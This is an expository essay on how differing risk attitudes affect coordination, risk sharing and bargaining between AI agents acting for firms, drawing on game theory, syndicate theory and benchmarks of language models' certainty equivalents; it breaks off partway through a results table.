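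If one agent is risk-neutral, a cautious partner is enough to make hare risk-dominant. Stag is risk-dominant if the two agents' thresholds add up to less than 1, but the risk-neutral agent's 0.5 and the cautious agent's 0.71 add up to 1.21. A sufficiently risk-seeking partner can compensate for the cautious agent. For example, an agent whose utility is the square of its payoff has a threshold of 0.25, which brings the total to 0.96. Unlike collective alignment, the risk-dominance test doesn't depend on how one agent's utility compares with the other's, since multiplying one agent's utilities by ten multiplies both of the products the test compares by ten.

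However, risk dominance doesn't predict what a particular pair will do. If the risk-seeking agent and the square-root agent both set p at 0.6, one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, even though stag is risk-dominant for them. It is also unsettled which criterion rational players should follow. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority where it conflicts with risk dominance, but Harsanyi dropped that priority in a 1995 theory. The difficulty with payoff dominance is that wanting the better equilibrium gives an agent no reason to hunt stag unless it also expects its partner to do so.

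### Counting risk aversion twice

In the calculations so far, the payoffs were amounts of something, and the square root turned them into utilities. If an assessor instead receives a table of utilities, those numbers already include the agent's risk aversion. The square-root agent's table would contain 2, 1.41 and 0, and the assessor should average them as they are. An assessor who took square roots again to account for the agent's caution would get a threshold of 0.84 instead of 0.71, and at p = 0.75 would wrongly predict that the agent hunts hare.

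This mistake is easy to make because authors often use "utility" for any numerical reward. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) argues that expected utility can give too little weight to rare but very large losses. In its example, two cars are stuck behind slow tractors. A car that overtakes alone gets a payoff of 20 and leaves the other with 0. Both get 5 if they stay in lane and −50 if they overtake together. If the other car overtakes only 1% of the time, overtaking has by far the higher average payoff.

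To fix this, they subtract a penalty of γ times the variance of the payoff, where γ is the strength of the agent's risk aversion. With small errors in both cars' choices, overtaking is worth about 20 − 47.6γ and staying in lane about 5 − 0.32γ, so the agent stays in lane once γ exceeds about 0.32. If the −50 were a utility in the strict sense, it would already reflect how much the principal wants to avoid that outcome, and the penalty would count that aversion twice. Their argument makes better sense if the numbers are rewards, such as points or money.

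A variance penalty lowers an option's score for unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. At γ = 0.32, an agent would refuse a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100, because the penalty of about 32 outweighs the average gain of 1. In the stag hunt, an agent that puts the probability p of its partner hunting stag at 0.6 switches to hare once γ passes about 0.10. Slumbers and colleagues report that their agents settled on the safe choice in a simulated stag hunt, while agents trained on other equilibrium concepts did not. The safe choice pays half as much as hunting stag together, so whether it is an improvement depends on how reliable the partner is.

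Other theories separate risk attitude from utility on purpose. The best known in philosophy is risk-weighted expected utility, which Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble with two possible results, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better result and r is a function that describes how much weight the agent gives to a chance of improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives a 60% chance of improvement a weight of only 0.36. For such an agent, even if its utility equals its payoff, hunting stag is worth 4p², so its threshold is also 0.71. If it had square-root utility as well, its threshold would be 0.84. That is the figure the careless assessor reached, but here it would be correct, because this agent really does have two sources of caution.

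One game isn't enough for an assessor to tell these kinds of caution apart, and the difference matters when the stakes change. The next table compares four agents' thresholds in the original stag hunt with their thresholds when every payoff increases by 10 and when every payoff is multiplied by 10. The third agent has the exponential utility function from the carrier example, with its risk tolerance set so that it starts with the same threshold as the others.

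| Agent | Original payoffs | 10 added | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Square-root utility** | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| **Exponential utility, T = 2.27** | 0.71 | 0.71 | over 0.99 |
| **Buchak's theory, r(p) = p²** | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Three agents that look identical at the initial stakes would coordinate differently at other stakes. When payoffs are ten times as large, the exponential agent hunts hare unless it is almost certain that its partner will hunt stag. An assessor who measured its threshold in small deals would badly misjudge its threshold in large ones.

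Philosophers disagree about whether preferences like those in the last row are rational. They violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Critics object that an agent with such preferences may make a plan and later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Buchak defends these preferences by arguing that one can reasonably care about how bad the worst case is, as well as about the average. An assessor doesn't need to settle this argument, but does need to know whether an agent has such preferences.

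### Learning to hunt on a grid

Agents often learn what to expect of a partner from experience. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents by trial and error in a stag hunt with the same payoffs of 4, 2 and 0. The agents moved around a nine-by-nine grid, with hares near their starting points and stags in the corners. After picking up a hare or a stag, an agent had to meet its partner to collect a payoff, then started again. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of 75 steps each.

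The less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a combined return of nearly 60 per episode. The more risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned nearly 20. Payoffs of 4 for stag and 2 for hare would produce only a twofold gap, so the pairs must also have differed in how often they met or chose different prey.

The researchers then made one partner erratic. At each step, it had a set probability of ignoring its training and repeating a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. The cautious agents kept most of their original return at every level of disruption, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply. But this comparison measures each agent against its own starting point. If partners split the returns equally, a stag hunter that fell from 30 to 15 would seem much more fragile than a hare hunter that stayed at 10, even though it still earned more.

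Risk aversion did less harm in a second game, Overcooked, in which two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Risk-averse pairs did about as well as risk-neutral pairs. When paired with a partner that was erratic 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less risk-averse and risk-neutral agents kept under 40%. The moderately risk-averse agents also did well in cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they didn't train with. So risk aversion may make an agent a better partner for unfamiliar agents when it doesn't lead the agent to give up on the best joint outcome.

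These results come from a single random seed. Both agents in each training pair also had the same risk setting, so the stag hunt experiment didn't test mismatched attitudes, which Gonzales and colleagues leave to future work. They also define their risk parameter inconsistently. In the formal definition, higher values mean more risk aversion, but in the description of the experiments, they mean less. The risk-neutral agents also learned to hunt stag, which fits the second reading better.

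### Which convention a population reaches

Agents that belong to many firms may meet a succession of partners and gradually develop a convention. Mohammadi and colleagues model this with a population in which agents meet at random and reconsider their choices one at a time. An agent that reconsiders looks at the share of the population hunting stag and normally picks the option with the higher certainty equivalent, but occasionally makes a mistake. All the agents have the same exponential utility function. In the stag hunt, a risk-averse agent then hunts stag if the share doing so exceeds

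1 / (1 + exp(−2/T)).

For agents with T = 2, the threshold is about 0.73. If 100 such agents all hunt hare, it takes 74 mistakes to make stag the better choice. If they all hunt stag, it takes only 27 mistakes to make hare the better choice. Because leaving hare takes more mistakes, the population spends nearly all its time there as mistakes become rarer. More generally, when the equilibrium with the best joint payoff differs from the one with the best worst case, a single cutoff in risk attitude determines where a large enough population ends up. Populations more risk-seeking than the cutoff end up at the equilibrium with the best joint payoff, and more risk-averse ones end up at the one with the best worst case. In this stag hunt, the cutoff is risk neutrality.

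Sometimes the option with the best joint payoff also has the best worst case. This would be true of stag if a lone stag hunter got 1 and a hare hunter whose partner chose stag got nothing. The population would then settle on stag whatever its risk attitude. An assessor who finds this structure has much less reason to worry about differences in caution.

Risk attitude can also affect who gets the better deal. In one simulation, two groups of 100 agents, A and B, had to settle on one of two conventions. Each agent in group A received 7 under the first convention and 4 under the second, while each agent in group B received 5 and 6. Agents in group A could also guarantee themselves 4 by choosing the second convention, whatever their partners did. The more risk-averse group A was, the more often the population ended up near the second convention, which group B preferred. Similarly, a factory's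 agent might agree to the higher delivery fee to avoid the risk of an idle line if the supplier's agent is less risk-averse.

### Populations that stay divided

*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) shows that a mixed population may not learn to overcome the mismatch that kept the risk-neutral agent and its cautious partner from coordinating. The paper models two groups with the same payoffs but different risk attitudes, and examines when the population will polarise, with the bolder group hunting stag and the more cautious group hunting hare.

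The division sustains itself if the bolder group's share of the population, s, lies between the two groups' thresholds. The bold agents then see enough stag hunters to continue, and the cautious agents see too few to join them. For polarisation to be the long-run outcome in a large population despite occasional mistakes, s has to satisfy a stricter condition:

2 × (bold threshold) < s < 2 × (cautious threshold) − 1.

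A population can stay divided only if the agents' thresholds differ by more than 0.5. The gap of 0.21 between the risk-neutral and square-root agents is too small for that, but it can still cause coordination to fail in a single meeting.

In the main example, a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if its partner hunts hare, which makes hare strictly risk-dominant, as the theorem requires. Strongly risk-seeking agents with a threshold of 0.02 make up 30% of the population, and risk-averse agents with a threshold of 0.88 make up the rest. The condition holds because the risk-seeking share, 0.30, lies between 0.04 and 0.76. With 100 agents, 3 mistakes are enough to move the population from all hare to the divided state, but moving it back takes 28. Moving from all stag to the divided state takes 13 mistakes, and moving back to all stag takes 58.

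The average payoff in the divided state is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 each agent would get if everyone hunted hare and about half the 4 each would get if everyone hunted stag. The bold agents average 1.2, while the cautious ones average 2.3 because they benefit from partners who hunt stag in vain. Even the cautious agents would be better off if everyone hunted stag.

Making some agents bolder can make the outcome worse. Suppose a planner starts with a risk-neutral population in the same game and makes a fraction of the agents strongly risk-seeking. If the fraction is below about 4%, everyone still ends up hunting hare. Between 4% and a third, the population divides and its average payoff falls below 2. Everyone moves to stag only when the fraction is above a third, and making the chosen agents even bolder doesn't reduce the share needed. A firm that controls a small part of a market therefore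 can't bring about the better convention by making its own agents bolder, and its principal may bear the loss from trying.

### What carries over to language-model agents

None of these studies used language models. The agents in the population models have a fixed risk parameter, know the payoffs and never communicate. A deployed purchasing agent could ask whether the other firm has booked its half of the truck, demand a deposit or refer the choice to its principal. Any of these might raise its estimate of p above its threshold, or end the attempt to cooperate before anyone loses. But messages help only if the recipient believes them, and an agent that merely says it will hunt stag may not raise a cautious partner's estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.71.

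It is also uncertain whether a language-model agent has a stable threshold. Its choices might depend on its instructions or on how the options are worded, which would need to be tested. The stag hunt arithmetic would apply to any agent, including a language-model agent, that consistently behaved as if it had a threshold. The long-run results also require many encounters among agents whose attitudes stay the same. The mixed-population model does not estimate how long the process takes, and firms may replace their agents well before it finishes.

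A direct test would pair language-model agents with different instructions about risk and give both the same information about how often partners cooperate. Repeating the test at several stake sizes, with and without messages between the agents, would show whether mismatches cluster between the two agents' thresholds, as the theory predicts.

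## When can agents with different risk attitudes share a decision?

In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag bears the whole loss if its partner hunts hare. Commercial partners can often divide a risk, so an agent may accept a venture it would refuse alone if a more risk-tolerant partner takes on part of the risk.

Suppose a liquidator offers two parts dealers a consignment of surplus stock. In thousands of dollars, the profit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 5 and variance 350, so the consignment loses money about 39% of the time. If an agent has exponential utility with risk tolerance T, its certainty equivalent for such a payoff is

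mean − variance / (2T).

One dealer's agent has a risk tolerance of 10 and values the consignment at −12.5, while the other has a tolerance of 30 and values it at about −0.8, so neither would buy it alone. Suppose they buy it together and the more cautious agent takes a quarter. Its average profit is then a quarter of the total, but its variance is only a sixteenth, because variance depends on the square of the share. That quarter is worth about 0.16 to the cautious agent, and the remaining three quarters are worth about 0.47 to the bolder one. Together they value the consignment at about 0.6, as a single agent with a tolerance of 40 would.

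The division matters. If the cautious agent takes a share s, the two agents' combined cost of bearing the risk is

175 × (s²/10 + (1 − s)²/30),

which is lowest when s is a quarter, so that each share is proportional to its holder's tolerance. With equal shares, the cautious agent loses the equivalent of 1.9 and the bolder one gains 1.0, which is too little to buy the other's consent. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, offers a way to see why they disagree. Dividing an agent's tolerance by its share gives the tolerance with which it would like the whole venture run. With equal shares, the agents want tolerances of 20 and 60. With shares of 1:3, both want 40.

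Two agents with tolerances of 20 each would also accept the consignment, so the gain doesn't depend on their having different tolerances. But if each already held half, they would have nothing to trade, whereas the agents with tolerances of 10 and 30 would gain the equivalent of about 1.5 by moving from equal shares to 1:3.

A promise of compensation can divide a risk in the same way. In the carrier example, the cheaper carrier was worth about $68 to the supplier's agent (risk tolerance $50,000) and about −$402 to the factory's agent (risk tolerance $5,000), so the supplier couldn't pay the factory enough to consent and still gain. Suppose the supplier promises the factory $6,545 if the part is late, in return for $375 of the factory's saving. The factory then bears one eleventh of the combined loss from lateness, which matches its share of the combined tolerance. Each agent then prefers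 the cheaper carrier by about $40.

Principals may have other reasons to reject such a division. *Risk Sharing and Group Decision Making* (Eliashberg and Winkler, 1981) lets each member of a group have preferences about everyone's payoffs, including about whether the division is fair. A dealer might think it unfair that its partner gets three quarters of the expected profit. If the dealer tells its agent to insist on equal shares, the two agents will turn the consignment down.

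A mismatch between two firms' agents may also come from whoever set their risk tolerances. Smith considers a shareholder who has a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 and owns a millionth of a company worth $10 billion. This shareholder would want the company to have a tolerance of $100 billion. Smith concludes that a company with reasonably diversified shareholders should have a tolerance at least as large as its own value. Interviews with top executives, however, have typically suggested a tolerance of about one sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Unmodelled costs of financial distress might explain part of the gap, but Smith doubts that they explain all of it. Executives whose savings and careers are tied to one firm have personal reasons to be cautious. If an agent's tolerance came from such an executive, correcting its instructions may remove what looked like a conflict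 between the two firms.

### When a group can act as one decision-maker

Wilson (1968), in *The Theory of Syndicates*, studied groups that must make one decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. He called such a group a syndicate and asked when it behaves like a single person with one utility function and one set of probabilities.

If a group's members agree on the probabilities and divide the payoff efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances, and each member's share of the next dollar is proportional to its own tolerance. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, restate these results and examine what happens when tolerances change with wealth. An agent with exponential utility has the same tolerance at every level of wealth, while an agent with logarithmic utility has a tolerance equal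 to its wealth. If an exponential agent with a tolerance of 30 shares a payoff with a logarithmic agent whose wealth is 30, each should take half of the next dollar. If the logarithmic agent's wealth rises to 90, it should take three quarters. No fixed percentage is efficient for this pair, so a simple contract with fixed percentages will lose some of the gain from sharing risk.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, ask whether three oil companies need to agree on how to split costs and revenues before they decide whether to buy a drilling lease. They can decide first if their utility functions have the same shape, meaning all are exponential, all logarithmic or all the same power of wealth, with wealth measured from a suitable base for each company. The group's ranking of risks then doesn't depend on how the members divide them, and it is efficient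 to split each risk by fixed percentages plus fixed side payments.

Other groups have to consider the choice and the division together. The better of two leases may depend on who gets the larger share. Such groups can accept a random choice between two risks even when they would reject either risk by itself. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple choosing between tennis in the Bahamas and shopping in Paris. If each would gain 3 from their preferred trip and lose 2 from the other, each will veto the other's preferred trip. A coin toss gives each an expected gain of 0.5, so both may agree to it.

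Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that, outside the same-shape groups, gambles of this kind exist at almost every starting position. *Efficient Risk Sharing* (Pratt, 2000) later identified the remaining exceptions, which are particular linear divisions that happen to make the members' utilities agree. The theorem doesn't show how often such gambles arise in practice, and Pratt and Zeckhauser allow that they may be rare. For an assessor, the more common problem is probably that two agents' approval of a project means little until they have agreed on their shares.

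### When the agents disagree about probabilities

Differences in belief make a consistent group harder to form. In his theorem for this case, Wilson claimed that a group acts like one rational person if and only if it uses a linear sharing rule. Under such a rule, each member receives a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the payoff, though both may depend on which event occurs. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected him in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary.

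Their earlier draft, *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981), contains a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and different beliefs, and the third has square-root utility and a belief halfway between theirs. The logarithmic pair can act as one decision-maker that holds their average belief. The third member already holds that belief, so all three can act as one even though their sharing rule is nonlinear. If one of the logarithmic members left, the remaining two could no longer act as one.

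Linear sharing is still necessary if the group has to stay consistent whatever its members believe. That requirement suits agents from different firms, since they will receive different news and their partners may change. A newcomer to a linear syndicate can treat the existing members as a single partner, but in the three-member example a newcomer might need to know each member's beliefs and utility.

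Linear sharing doesn't settle whose beliefs count. Two logarithmic agents share linearly, but their group's belief is an average weighted by how much the group favours each member, so a shift in bargaining power changes what the group appears to believe. Pratt and Zeckhauser's stricter standard requires that the group's choices not depend on those weights. When beliefs differ, only groups whose members all have exponential utility meet it. In such groups, each member's influence on the group's belief depends on its risk tolerance. *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2003) similarly shows that, in groups generally, the group's pessimism is the average of its members' pessimism, weighted by their risk tolerances.

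Suppose the agents with risk tolerances of 10 and 30 put the chance of a new tariff at 80% and 40%. By Pratt and Zeckhauser's formula, they should act as though the chance were about 51%, which is closer to the bolder agent's estimate. They should also make a side bet in which the cautious agent receives 5.2 if the tariff passes and pays 8.2 if it doesn't. After allowing for risk, the bet is worth 0.7 to the cautious agent and 2.1 to the bolder one.

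### Spurious unanimity

The bet only moves money from one dealer to the other, yet an assessor who added up the agents' valuations would value it at 2.8. Both agents accept the bet only because they assign different probabilities to a tariff. If they assigned the same probability, whatever one expected to gain, the other would expect to lose.

The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates it with a state whose citizens all want it to leave a union. Some want to be open to the wider world and believe leaving will achieve this, while others want isolation and believe leaving will achieve that. At least one group will be disappointed, so their unanimity is weak evidence that leaving is good for them.

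Mongin also proved in 1995 that a group whose members hold different beliefs generally can't both maximise expected utility and follow every unanimous preference of its members. Wilson's syndicates avoid this result because they rank only total payoffs and can settle differences of belief with side bets. A group that ranks complete outcomes, including who gets what, must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference or give up maximising expected utility.

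One response, from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in 2004, is to respect unanimity only when the options depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted averages of its members'. Their example is a duel, to which Dietrich adds numbers. Two gentlemen each put their own chance of winning at 85%. If not dueling has a value of 0, the first man values winning at 1 and losing at −5, while the second, who doesn't fear death, values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Both want to fight. With equal weights, the group puts each man's chance of winning at 50% and values the duel at −0.75, so it rejects the duel.

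Dietrich objects that such a group can't learn consistently. Suppose both gentlemen discover that the second doesn't have the better weapon, though he had thought he probably did. The first man's estimate of his own chance rises to 94%, and the second man's estimate of it rises to 50%. These average to 72%, and the group still refuses the duel. But if the group had updated its own earlier probabilities by the same rule the gentlemen used, it would have reached 83% and accepted. Its decision depends on whether the members pool their beliefs before or after they hear the news. A geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, avoids this problem. The dealers' 51% is such an average, so they would reach the same joint belief in either order.

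An agreement between agents with different beliefs can still be acceptable. For example, two firms may trade partly because they expect different prices, yet both gain because one needs the goods more. To check whether an agreement depends on different beliefs, an assessor can record the probabilities behind each agent's approval and recalculate each agent's gain with a common set. If both agents still gain under every plausible common set, their disagreement is harmless. If one gains only under its own forecast, the assessor should find out why the other agent's forecast differs.

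### When the risk cannot be divided

Some risks fall on everyone in full. Suppose two firms must make the same choice about adopting untested software, which would give each firm its own payoff with mean 5 and variance 200. With risk tolerances of 10 and 30, their agents value adoption at −5 and about 1.7, respectively. If both must approve, the firms refuse the software. If either can commit both firms, they adopt it, even though the more cautious agent would pay up to 5 to avoid it.

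A side payment can still help when the bolder agent gains more from adoption than the cautious agent loses. With a variance of 120, the cautious agent would value adoption at −1 and the bolder agent at 3, so a payment of 2 from the bolder agent to the cautious one would leave each with a gain of 1. With a variance of 200, no payment would make adoption acceptable to both.

Real decision-makers also make mistakes, which widens the gap between the two approval rules. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) models members whose probability of approving a project rises with its utility to them. If two members each have a 50% chance of approving, the group approves 25% of the time when it requires unanimity and 75% of the time when one approval is enough. The paper then works out the utility function that would make a single person approve at the same rates as the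 group. This function stays close to the lowest of the members' utilities under unanimity and close to the highest when one approval is enough.

In one example, two members' utilities for a project that pays x are 5 + x and −5 + 3x, and the group considers a bet that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. If approval must be unanimous, the group values the bet the same as a sure loss of 2.5. If any one member can approve, it values the bet the same as a sure gain of 4.4. The group would accept the bet only if the chance of winning were at least 73% under unanimity, or at least 11% if one approval is enough.

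These figures probably overstate the contrast. One member would accept the bet with at least a 25% chance of winning, and the other with at least 58%. If they voted on the bet as a whole, the threshold would therefore be about 58% under unanimity and 25% if one approval were enough. Csaszar and Eklund get more extreme figures because they derive the group's utility from votes on known payoffs and then assume that it also applies to bets. Even without that assumption, unanimity moves the group towards its most cautious member, while requiring only one approval moves it towards its boldest.

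The effect grows with the size of the group. If each of ten agents independently approves a good project 90% of the time, all ten approve it only about 35% of the time. If each wrongly approves a bad project 10% of the time, at least one of them does so about 65% of the time. Agents that run on the same language model may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them changes less. Csaszar and Eklund suggest treating an AI system as another member of the organisation, with its own utility function and errors. A firm would then have to choose the system's risk attitude together with its role, since a cautious agent has much more influence when its approval is required than when any one agent's approval is enough.

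Experiments with people suggest that groups decide more rationally than individuals in some ways and less rationally in others. In *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, groups were less likely than individuals to choose an option that was plainly worse than another. But in choices designed to test the independence axiom, combining the members' votes made groups deviate from expected utility theory more than individuals did.

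### Who gets the better terms

Even when two agents can reach a deal, a difference in risk aversion may determine how they split the proceeds. John Nash's bargaining solution (1950) selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over having no deal. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that under this solution a party does better when its opponent is more risk-averse.

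Suppose two agents are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each gets 50 if both are risk-neutral. If one is risk-averse, with square-root utility, the solution maximises x × √(100 − x), where x is the risk-neutral agent's amount. The risk-neutral agent then gets about 67 and the risk-averse agent about 33.

Risk aversion matters even though the final division involves no risk, because holding out for more risks losing the deal. Suppose the risk-neutral agent demands 60 instead of an even split of 50 each. The cautious agent prefers to accept 40 if holding out for 50 carries more than about an 11% chance of breakdown. The risk-neutral agent would withdraw its demand only if that chance exceeded about 17%. The cautious agent therefore has more reason to give way.

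This can make two agents incompatible under the working definition. In the delivery example, suppose each firm must gain at least $3,000 and the agents can name any fee. Two risk-neutral agents would split the $7,000 gain equally, so both firms would meet the minimum. If the supplier's agent has square-root utility, the deal still goes through, but the supplier gains only about $2,333, which is below the minimum.

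Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found that risk aversion need not be a disadvantage when the agreement itself is risky. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept a deal that could leave it worse off than no deal. For example, an agent with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 20 might bargain over 100 with a risk-neutral partner. If the division is certain, the risk-averse agent gets about 30. If carrying out the deal also exposes it to a normally distributed gain or loss with mean 0 and variance 2,000, which it can't pass on, the Nash solution gives it about 69. That is more than the 50 a risk-neutral agent would get in its place, but 50 of the 69 only compensates it for the risk.

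An assessor therefore needs to know where the risk lies before predicting which principal will do worse. The prediction also depends on the bargaining model. The economist Martin Osborne studied a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede, and found that greater risk aversion in one party could hurt its opponent. A party in such a contest might want to seem more cautious than it is, so an agent's account of its own risk attitude is not always reliable.

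### How risk limits combine

Risk limits don't combine in the way that risk tolerances do. Suppose ten agents run successive stages of a delivery, and each keeps its chance of failure within its principal's limit of 1%. If any one failure stops the delivery and the failures are independent, the chance that the delivery fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Each of the ten agents has stayed within its 1% limit, but the customer faces nearly ten times the risk that any of the principals accepted. The chance of the delivery failing would be 10% if no two agents failed together and 1% if all ten always did. To keep that chance within 1% whatever the pattern of failures, each agent would need a limit of 0.1%.

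If the ten agents are backups for one another, the delivery fails only when all of them fail. The chance of that is negligible if their failures are independent, but a shared cause, such as a fault in a model that all ten use, could raise it to 1%. Correlated failures therefore reduce the risk in a chain and increase it among backups, so an assessor has to know which structure the agents form.

Sharing losses can also make an agent exceed a limit it would have respected alone. Suppose ten firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000, and they agree to split every loss equally. Each firm's worst likely loss falls to $10,000, which a risk-averse principal would welcome, but its chance of losing something rises from 1% to 9.6%. A principal that had forbidden more than a 1% chance of loss would have to refuse, even though the arrangement makes large losses much less likely. Such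 a principal may have stated its limit badly. A limit that specified both the size and the probability of a loss would serve it better.

Limits on the size of a loss can also block efficient sharing. Under the compensation that reconciled the factory and supplier, the supplier bore about $14,500 of the $16,000 a late part would cost them. If the supplier is not allowed to risk more than $10,000, the factory has to bear at least $6,000. With the loss split $10,000 to $6,000, the agents value the risk at a combined cost of about $1,099, more than the $1,000 the cheaper carrier saves, so they again choose the dependable one.

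## How can an agent's objectives and risk attitude be measured?

The calculations so far started from known utilities and risk tolerances. For a real purchasing agent, an assessor has to measure them. The evidence can come from the principal's instructions, the agent's stated preferences, and its choices.

These sources can disagree. Suppose the factory's manager tells the purchasing agent to get the part by Friday at a good price. When an assessor asks about its priorities, the agent answers that price comes first, but in simulated negotiations it agrees to the $6,000 fee whenever the supplier hesitates. The instruction didn't specify how much delay a lower fee would justify, so even an obedient agent had to decide this for itself. Its answer to the assessor may only repeat what people usually say about purchasing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026)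 cites evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents. The agent's choices matter most for compatibility because the supplier's agent will have to deal with them. Assessors still need the instruction to judge whether the agent serves its principal.

### Why choices alone do not reveal an objective

Suppose the factory's agent names $6,000 in every simulated negotiation. It may want to save the factory money but expect the supplier to insist on the high fee. It may want the supplier to profit. Or it may want a low fee but bargain so badly that it always names the wrong figure.

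Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour then has at least three explanations:

- The planner is perfectly rational, and R rewards exactly what the agent does.
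- The planner always picks the worst action, and R is the negative of that reward.
- The planner ignores R altogether, and R is zero everywhere.

All three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Each of the three is about as short as an explanation can be, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with sensible goals and particular weaknesses, is likely to be longer.

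An assessor therefore has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and the assumption affects the answer. Suppose an agent picks the cheaper of two suppliers 70% of the time. A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of picking an option

1 / (1 + exp(−d/n)),

where d is how much more the agent values that option and n is the amount of noise in its choices. A 70% share means that d is 0.85 times n. If the assessor assumes that n is $100, the agent values the cheaper supplier by $85 more. If the assessor assumes $1,000, the same choices imply a difference of about $850.

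Recent work on language models tests part of the rationality assumption. Researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, then look for a utility function that fits its choices. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can fit all three choices. Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that a single utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. However, *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) offered models trade-offs involving factors such as their own computing power or shutdown, and found coherent preferences in only a small minority of cases.

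A good fit makes it more reasonable to treat a model's choices as purposeful. The theorem still applies, because an agent that consistently picked what it liked least would fit just as well. A good fit also doesn't show that the same utilities will guide the model when it negotiates for a factory.

### Finding a certainty equivalent

Risk attitude is easier to test than objectives, because the experimenter decides what is at stake. In a benchmark from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson and colleagues adapted a method from experiments on people. In the basic version, a prompt tells the model that it is playing a game in which it chooses between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The tokens have no use outside the game.

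The gamble averages 10 tokens. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15, which makes eleven different choices, and the researchers put each one to the model 50 times. They record how often the model takes each sure amount and fit a curve to the results:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))).

Here x is the sure amount, and a and b are the values that best match the model's answers. The certainty equivalent is −a/b, the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, which is the average gain the model gives up for certainty.

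GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 had 9.29 and GPT-5.6 had 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble averages 10 tokens. The half-token gap arises because the sure offers were all whole numbers. A risk-neutral model gambles when offered 9 and is indifferent at 10, where both options are worth the same on average. If it takes the sure amount at 10, its curve crosses 50% at about 9.5.

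The change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 is large enough that a firm upgrading its agent's model could create a mismatch with a trading partner, even if the agent's instructions stay the same. An assessor would therefore need to repeat the test after each upgrade.

Risk premiums from different gambles are hard to compare because the largest possible premium depends on the payoffs. A gamble between 9 and 11 tokens can't produce a premium above 10% of its average payoff unless the agent would give it up for a sure amount below 9 tokens, while a gamble between 0 and 20 can produce a premium of up to 100%. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also report where the certainty equivalent falls between the two payoffs, on a scale from 0 (the lower payoff) to 1 (the higher payoff), with 0.5 meaning risk neutrality. A certainty equivalent of 8 on the original gamble becomes 0.4 on this scale.

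The researchers suspect that newer models are closer to risk-neutral because these models calculate the gamble's average payoff and act on it. Earlier OpenAI models moved towards neutrality when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all the offers together, both of which make the calculation easier. Failure to calculate isn't the whole explanation, because in realistic scenarios most of the older models usually worked out the averages correctly but gave more weight to details of the story. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

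If this explanation is right, the measured risk attitude reflects a procedure that the model applies when a problem gives exact numbers. Negotiations seldom do, so an agent that is reliably risk-neutral about token gambles might behave differently when it has to estimate the chance that a carrier will be late.

### Acting for a human

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. When the recipient was a human or another AI system, they prompted the model to estimate what that recipient would prefer. The gambles again averaged 10 tokens. These are the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models.

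| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
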